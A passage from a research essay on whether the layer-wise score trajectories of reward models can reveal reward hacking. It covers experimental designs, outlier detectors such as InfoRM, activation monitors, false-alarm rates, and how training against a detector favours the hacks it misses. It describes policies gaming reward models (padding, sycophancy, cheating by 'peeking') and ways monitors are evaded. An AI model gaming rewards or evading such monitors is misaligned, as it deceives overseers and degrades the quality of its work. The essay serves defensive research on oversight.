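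But a feature may be available long before it affects the score, like the stored calculation error in the earlier example. Suppose a reward model detects headings at layer 2, but a single MLP at layer 29 raises the score for both headings and correctness. The hacked and sound preferences would then appear in the score at the same layer, even though the hacked one relied on much simpler information. The early-shortcut hypothesis would be right only about when the information becomes available.

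### A matched-pair experiment

To decide between the hypotheses, researchers need to measure the effects of padding and correctness separately, at every layer and on the same prompts. This takes four responses to each prompt: a concise correct one, a concise incorrect one, and a padded version of each. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues have already produced all but the padded incorrect response.

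Let C and I be the reward-lens scores of the concise correct and incorrect responses after a given layer, and C′ and I′ the scores of the padded versions. Then

quality effect Q = ½[(C − I) + (C′ − I′)]

padding effect P = ½[(C′ − C) + (I′ − I)]

I′ − C = P − Q

The last line follows from the other two and holds exactly at every layer. It splits the padded wrong answer's margin over the concise right one into a part due to padding and a part due to quality. If the final scores are C = 4, I = 1, C′ = 9 and I′ = 6, then Q is 3, P is 5, and the padded wrong answer wins by 2, as in the egg example. Only prompts where the final C is above I should count, because otherwise the model would choose wrongly even without padding.

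The hypotheses now make different predictions about P and Q:

| Measurement | Early shortcut | Late override |
|---|---|---|
| Which effect first reaches half its final size | Padding | Quality |
| I′ − C in the middle layers | Positive | Negative |
| Which information first reaches the last token, according to patching | Padding | Quality |

For the patching test, one would run the model on the concise correct response and replace its last-token state after a given layer with the state from another response. Using the padded correct response shows whether information about padding has reached the last token by that layer, because both responses are correct. Using the concise incorrect response does the same for quality. All four responses should end with the same few words, apart from the answer itself, so that the patch doesn't also introduce a different ending.

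Networks settle easy examples in earlier layers, so the comparison must control for difficulty. Measuring P and Q on the same problem controls for much of the difference in difficulty, but comparing hacked with sound choices also requires matched problems. One could pair a prompt where the padded wrong answer wins by 2 points with one where it loses by 2, as long as the concise correct answer beats the concise incorrect one by about 3 points in both. The two prompts would then have similar difficulty, judged by the model's own scores, and final margins of the same size.

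The size of the final margin can shift the measured depth in either direction. As with ArmoRM, a small margin can reach half its final value early through a chance fluctuation. But when Baldock and colleagues reduced a network's output margins, its predictions settled only in the last hidden layers. Unless the comparison controls for final margin size, a difference in depth between hacked and sound preferences might only reflect the smaller margins of hacked pairs, in which padding and quality partly cancel.

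Choosing hacked pairs by their final scores introduces another bias. If padding and quality have equal effects on average, and the last few layers add large random amounts to the margin, the padded wrong answer will end up ahead mostly in pairs where those layers happened to shift the margin toward it. This looks like a late override. To avoid this bias, researchers can write two padded versions of each response, use one to identify the prompts with hacked preferences, and measure the trajectories on the other.

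A tuned readout would need training pairs whose final margins are unrelated to length. Otherwise it could produce the false early preference for length described earlier.

The experiment could need only about 270 prompts. That would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of one layer in a 32-layer model, assuming that the depths for padding and quality vary independently and that each has a standard deviation of 0.13, the same as Skywork's depths for helpfulness.

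For sycophancy, the design needs only two responses, one correct and one incorrect, and two prompts, one in which the user suggests the correct answer and one in which the user suggests the incorrect one. The average of the correct answer's margins under the two prompts gives the effect of quality, and half their difference gives the effect of agreement. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a comparable measure in three language models, the logit of the unbiased answer minus that of the sycophantic one, at every layer of a tuned lens. Running the padding and sycophancy versions on the same reward model would show whether the two preferences develop differently across its layers.

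## Could trajectories reveal that a reward model is being exploited?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model's layer trajectories can reveal that a policy is exploiting it. Researchers have detected related problems from activations, in one case inside a specially built reward model, but few checked whether response length or the final output would have worked as well. We also don't know whether hacked preferences form at unusual layers. A trajectory detector is therefore worth testing, but developers shouldn't rely on one yet.

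### How a trajectory detector would work

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response and the reward model gives it one score, so there is no preference pair and no margin. Developers could pair each new response with one that the original language model wrote for the same prompt, which they need to generate and score only once per prompt. The reward lens then gives the margin after every layer with almost no extra computation, because training already runs the reward model on each new response.

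The next step is to summarise each trajectory. The three invented responses below all beat the original response by 4 points in a reward model with eight layers:

| Response | Margins after layers 1 to 8 | Crystallisation depth | Sign changes | Largest jump, as share of final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.7, 2.7, 4.0 | 0.88 | 0 | 33% |
| Early lead | 0.2, 1.6, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.3, 4.0 | 0.38 | 0 | 35% |
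| Late reversal | −0.1, −0.4, −0.8, −1.0, −1.1, −0.7, 0.9, 4.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 78% |

The final margin cannot distinguish these responses, but the summaries can. A detector could also measure how far a whole trajectory lies from normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance D does this while taking into account how the margins at different layers vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of margins, μ is the average trajectory of responses that people have checked, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those trajectories. Suppose the margins of normal responses after layers 16 and 24 each have a standard deviation of 1 point, with a correlation of 0.9. A response 1.5 points above average at both layers has a distance of 1.5. A response 1.5 points above average at layer 16 and 1.5 below at layer 24 has a distance of 6.7, because these margins normally rise and fall together. The straight-line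 distance is 2.1 in both cases.

Developers would then choose a threshold, for example the distance that only 5 percent of normal responses exceed, and flag any response beyond it. Such an outlier detector needs no examples of hacks, so it could in principle find hacks that nobody has thought of.

However, trajectories can only reveal hacks whose high scores build up across the layers in an unusual way. If padding and real quality raise the score at the same layers, a padded answer and a good one may have the same trajectory. An excellent answer to a rare kind of question might also have an unusual trajectory and be mistaken for a hack.

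### Trajectories as warning signs in other models

The idea goes back at least to the tuned lens. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues recorded how a language model's predictions developed over its layers on ordinary prompts, and fitted standard outlier detectors to these trajectories. The detectors identified, with high accuracy, prompts with an inserted instruction to ignore the task. But such an instruction changes what the model is doing, so it probably disturbs the trajectory much more than padding in a response would.

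A comparison with final-layer confidence comes from Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo. Rathi used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct next token through the layers of small language models. The uncertainty score was

U = 1 − (αM + βE + γP)

where M is the share of layer steps at which the rank improved, E measures how early the token entered the top 100, and P is the share of layers it spent in the top ten. Over 32,453 tokens, this score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability. The AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where a second opinion would be most useful, the trajectory score did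 much worse, at 0.601 against 0.837.

Even the overall improvement is not evidence that trajectories would help in practice, because computing the score requires knowing the correct token. Anyone who knows that token can already tell from its rank after the last layer whether the model's top prediction is right. Rathi also fitted the weights α, β and γ on the full corpus, so the result isn't a test on new data.

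Xu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the LLM judge whose scores fell when a note claimed that reviewers had disliked the answer. They tried to predict from the judge's activations whether such a cue would lower its score by at least one point. At every layer, they projected the last token's state onto the directions associated with bias, then combined the projections in a logistic regression. On three benchmarks not used for training, the regression had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text.

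This is the best evidence so far that readings from many layers can predict an evaluator's errors. It doesn't show that the path through the layers matters, because none of the comparisons used the bias directions at just one layer. The tests used new benchmarks but the same kinds of bias as in training. Cues were easier to detect from the activations (AUROC 0.97) than their effects on the score (0.84 for the best-tuned detector), so a detector would flag some answers that the judge had scored fairly.

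### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

The closest existing detector for reward exploitation reads a reward model's internal state, though only at one point. InfoRM is a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Its training objective is

maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S the compressed vector, Y the human preference and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the vector for predicting preferences. The second penalises it for keeping other information about the text, such as length that doesn't affect quality. The possible values of S form the model's latent space.

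The original version, *InfoRM* (2024), detected exploitation by grouping the trained policy's responses into clusters and measuring how far these had moved from the original model's responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, D. If the original model's vectors are normally distributed in K dimensions, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which gives each new response a p-value. The detector flags responses with a p-value below 0.01 and reports the share it flags.

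They tested it on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overly cautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. These responses lay much further from the original distribution than the others. When a policy trained on a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first, then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy's responses fell late in these runs, so the rise in flags broadly coincided with the loss of quality.

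The method did not work in the latent space of a standard reward model, where outliers were more scattered and often weren't hacks. This is a serious concern for a trajectory detector, because distance from normal responses may mean little in models such as Skywork, which lack InfoRM's bottleneck. Developers can work around the problem by running InfoRM as a separate monitor, as Miao and colleagues did when they measured policies trained on standard reward models in InfoRM's latent space. The choice of distance measure also mattered, since hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance.

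It remains unclear how much of this success comes from length. Wordiness was one of GPT-4's criteria for a hack, and a word count would also detect it. A threshold of p < 0.01 flags 1 percent of normal responses by chance, so a flagged share of 1 percent is not evidence of exploitation.

### Monitors that read the policy

Other detectors look inside the policy. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the last layer shrinks the policy's hidden state h:

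energy loss = ‖h before the last layer‖₁ − ‖h after the last layer‖₁

The norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries. If the last layer changes (3, −2, 1) to (1, −1, 2), the norm falls from 6 to 4, so the energy loss is 2. Averaged over the tokens of a response, this loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in several language models, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Miao and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss reduces the maximum amount that a response can depend on its prompt. The actual dependence doesn't have to fall when the maximum does, so the proof makes a link between energy loss and weaker dependence on the prompt plausible but doesn't establish it.

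In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking that runs while the policy is generating a response. They fine-tuned three language models on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. The monitor applies sparse autoencoders to the last four layers and estimates, at each token, the probability that the activations come from a model fine-tuned on reward hacking. It then averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

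The monitor was trained only on the two pure versions and tested on the mixtures, with GPT-4o's judgments taken as the truth. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores may be less impressive than they look, because a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.90 if GPT-4o considered 82 percent of them hacks. The monitor also learned to recognise which training data a model had seen, which is different from recognising a hacked response. Its output did rise with the share of hacking examples in training, so it seems useful for comparing whole models.

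*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tracked a language model's hidden states from token to token and found that, on average, they shifted towards patterns associated with hacking before the first passage labelled as hacking. We can't infer from this average how many individual hacks a monitor would catch in time. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked 60 to 75 percent of the way through a model's layers for directions representing shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. Each direction classified all 20 held-out sentence pairs correctly. But with only 20 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 86 percent, and telling apart sentences about shortcuts is much easier than detecting when a model takes one.

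The success of these monitors is only weak evidence that a reward model's trajectories would reveal exploitation. A policy that writes code to cheat a test may represent the cheating while it plans the code. A reward model only evaluates finished text, and if a hack exploits its preferences, it may process the hack exactly as it processes a good answer. A policy may also have gradually started padding its answers because padding earned more reward, without representing it as a trick. A monitor trained on deliberate cheating could miss this padding.

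### What a trajectory has to add

A trajectory detector is only useful if it catches hacks that simpler methods miss. The most obvious simpler method is to measure response length. Suppose hacked responses average 400 words and normal ones 200, with both lengths normally distributed and a standard deviation of 100 for each. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.92, so a trajectory detector with the same AUROC might only be detecting length.

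Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, show how to check whether a hidden-state statistic only reflects the length of a response. Their statistic measures how much a reasoning model's hidden states change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that transform the state most. It was higher for correct solutions, especially in mathematics and science. But reasoning models also tend to write less when they solve a problem correctly, and the number of tokens alone was a competitive predictor of correctness. Furuya and Tanimura therefore compared solutions of similar length on a mathematics benchmark. The statistic still predicted correctness, so it contained at least some information beyond length.

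Work on LLM judges also shows that simple methods can be strong competitors. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that on RewardBench 2, a classifier that used only length agreed with the human labels 96 percent of the time, while a probe on the judges' activations reached 91 percent. Averaging the verdicts read from all layers also helped little on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where it raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

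More encouragingly, they found that on LLMBar the probe's confidence was much better at identifying cases where the judge was likely to be wrong than the judge's own verdict margin, which did worse than chance. The final output can therefore be a poor guide to the judge's errors, and activations can be a better one. But this improvement came from a trained probe rather than from the shape of a trajectory.

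A probe at a single layer has a clear advantage over a reward-lens trajectory because it can use the whole state, including any signs of padding that lie outside the reward direction. However, the trajectory could show at which layer a preference formed, which no single layer can show.

To find out whether this matters, researchers should fit a series of detectors to the same responses:

| Detector | Information used |
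|---|---|
| A | Final score and final margin |
| B | A plus response length |
| C | B plus the best single-layer probe |
| D | C plus the trajectory summaries |

The case for trajectories depends on how much better D performs than C on new data. If D catches 80 percent of hacks and C catches 79 percent at the same rate of false alarms, developers should use C. They should also compare C with a classifier that reads only the text, because a reward model's activations are calculated from the text.

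### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 responses are hacked, and the detector catches 80 percent of the hacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not hacked | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

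Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are right, or about 14 percent. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent. If 10 percent of the responses were hacked, 64 percent of the original detector's flags would be right.

A precision of 14 percent can still be useful for choosing which responses people should read. Reviewers would find about 58 hacks in a random sample of 5,750 responses, but 800 in the same number of flagged ones. Automatically penalising every flagged response, however, would penalise six good responses for every hacked one.

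Published accuracy figures are often based on a much higher share of errors. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that stops a training run when scores on separate evaluations show that the policy is exploiting its reward model. In simulations, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs. Both figures are possible only if more than a third of the simulated runs involved exploitation. If 5 percent did, and the program still stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs, at most 78 percent of its alarms would be correct. The approach is still an important competitor to trajectory detectors because it measures quality directly and doesn't require access to activations.

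Average precision can mislead in a similar way. Xu and colleagues' detector has an average precision of 0.97 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but this measures how well it identifies fair scores, which are the large majority. The text-only detector reached 0.93 even though it was not much better than guessing.

Developers can get more reliable information by monitoring the flagged share of a whole batch. If f is the flagged share, t the share of hacks caught and a the false-alarm rate, then

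estimated share of hacks = (f − a) / (t − a)

If t is 80 percent and a is 5 percent, a flagged share of 8 percent implies that 4 percent of responses are hacked. With 10,000 responses, chance alone moves the flagged share by only about 0.2 percentage points, so even a small rise in hacking would be noticeable. Batch monitoring is therefore the most promising use of a weak detector, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same.

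### When the policy changes

The error rates probably won't stay the same, because reinforcement learning changes the responses. As a policy improves, it may write in a clearer style or solve problems that the original model could not. If the detector flags some of these good responses because they are unusual, and its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, the formula will give an estimate of 4 percent hacked responses when none are hacked. A rising flagged share is therefore evidence that the policy has changed, but people still have to read some of the responses to find out whether the policy has got worse.

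Two experiments on judges show that detectors can fail on unfamiliar data. Xu and colleagues also trained a more flexible detector, which used more features of the activations. Its AUROC was 0.90 on familiar benchmarks but 0.75 on new ones, where the simpler detector did better. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on some judges and applied them to others, which raised agreement with human labels by 8 percentage points on LLMBar but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on two other benchmarks.

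New kinds of hack are harder to detect. A detector trained on padding can't be expected to catch unjustified confidence or agreement with the user, which may affect the score at different layers than padding does. An outlier detector doesn't need examples of hacks, but it will miss a new hack whose trajectory is ordinary.

Training a policy against the detector makes this worse, because it selects for the hacks that the detector misses. Suppose that 80 of 100 hacked responses are padded and 20 express false confidence. A detector that recognises only padding catches 80 percent of them. If a penalty for flagged responses then removes nine-tenths of the padded ones, 8 padded responses and 20 falsely confident ones remain. Hacked responses have fallen from 100 to 28, but the detector now catches only 29 percent of them. Further training could also increase false confidence, since it still earns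 reward without a penalty.

If a detector reads the policy's own activations, training can also defeat it by changing how the policy represents a hack without changing what the policy does. A frozen reward model gives the same activations for the same text, so a policy can evade a detector that reads those activations only by writing something different. The new text may be better, or it may be a hack with a more ordinary trajectory.

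Training against an internal signal can nevertheless work. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a policy played a number puzzle in which it could cheat by "peeking". Researchers penalised it using an activation direction associated with cheating, and peeking fell to at most 0.4 percent. The policy honestly solved 48 to 60 percent of the puzzles when they measured this direction in its own activations, and 71 percent when they ran its answers through a frozen model and measured the direction there. This gives some support for keeping the detector outside the network being trained. But peeking is a single, well-defined way to cheat, so the result doesn't show that the same penalty would work against the many flaws of a reward model.

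Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM's distance as a penalty, so that the policy maximised its reward minus a multiple of D. For Llama2-7B, one of their models, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy in 39 percent of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and the unpenalised policy in 16 percent. On a set of general instructions, the figures were 29 and 28 percent. The penalised policies also had few outliers, but that isn't independent evidence of success, because the training directly rewarded having few.

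### A study that could justify using one

Researchers should first plant known hacks. They could train several reward models on data in which a harmless phrase or a particular format usually accompanies the preferred response, and then train policies against those reward models. Removing the phrase or format from a response would show how much of the score depends on that feature. Planted hacks may be simpler than natural ones, so the study should also include responses saved throughout ordinary training runs.

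People should label these responses without seeing the reward, the detector's output or the stage of training. For each response that looks hacked, researchers should edit out the suspected feature and score the response again, as in the egg example, to separate hacked preferences from ordinary mistakes. The comparison group should include good responses with equally high scores and similar lengths, because if hacked responses scored higher than normal ones, the detector could identify them by score alone.

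Researchers should fix the detector and its threshold, then test the detector on prompts, reward models and kinds of hack they didn't use to build it. They should report the share of hacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1 percent, separately for early and late training. They should also compare when the detector first raises an alarm with when human ratings and separate evaluations begin to fall, because an alarm that comes after the evaluations have dropped adds little.

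The study would need many labelled responses. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 normal responses. Estimating an 80 percent catch rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 hacked responses. If only 1 percent of responses are hacked, finding 250 by random sampling would mean labelling about 25,000. Researchers can reduce this number by oversampling suspicious responses and weighting the results to correct for it.

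If a detector passed its tests, developers should at first use its flags only to choose responses for human review. If the reviewer confirms a hack, developers could label the response as worse than an honest answer to the same prompt and add the pair to the reward model's training data. This fixes the flaw in the reward model, which deleting flagged responses would leave in place. In the number puzzle, removing the attempts that involved peeking did not reliably stop the policy from cheating. Developers could also pause a training run and evaluate the policy if the share of flagged responses rises sharply.

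Activations might also help with the relabelling. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small language model on preference labels from LLMBar and tested it on new pairs. Its accuracy was 46 percent with labels from a judge's verdicts, 79 percent with labels from a probe on the same judge's activations, and 83 percent with human labels. But preferring shorter answers also works well on LLMBar, and on RewardBench 2 the probe's labels improved accuracy by only one to three points. Human reviewers should therefore check at least a sample of the new labels. They should also check a random sample of the responses that the detector didn't flag, since only those can show what it is missing.
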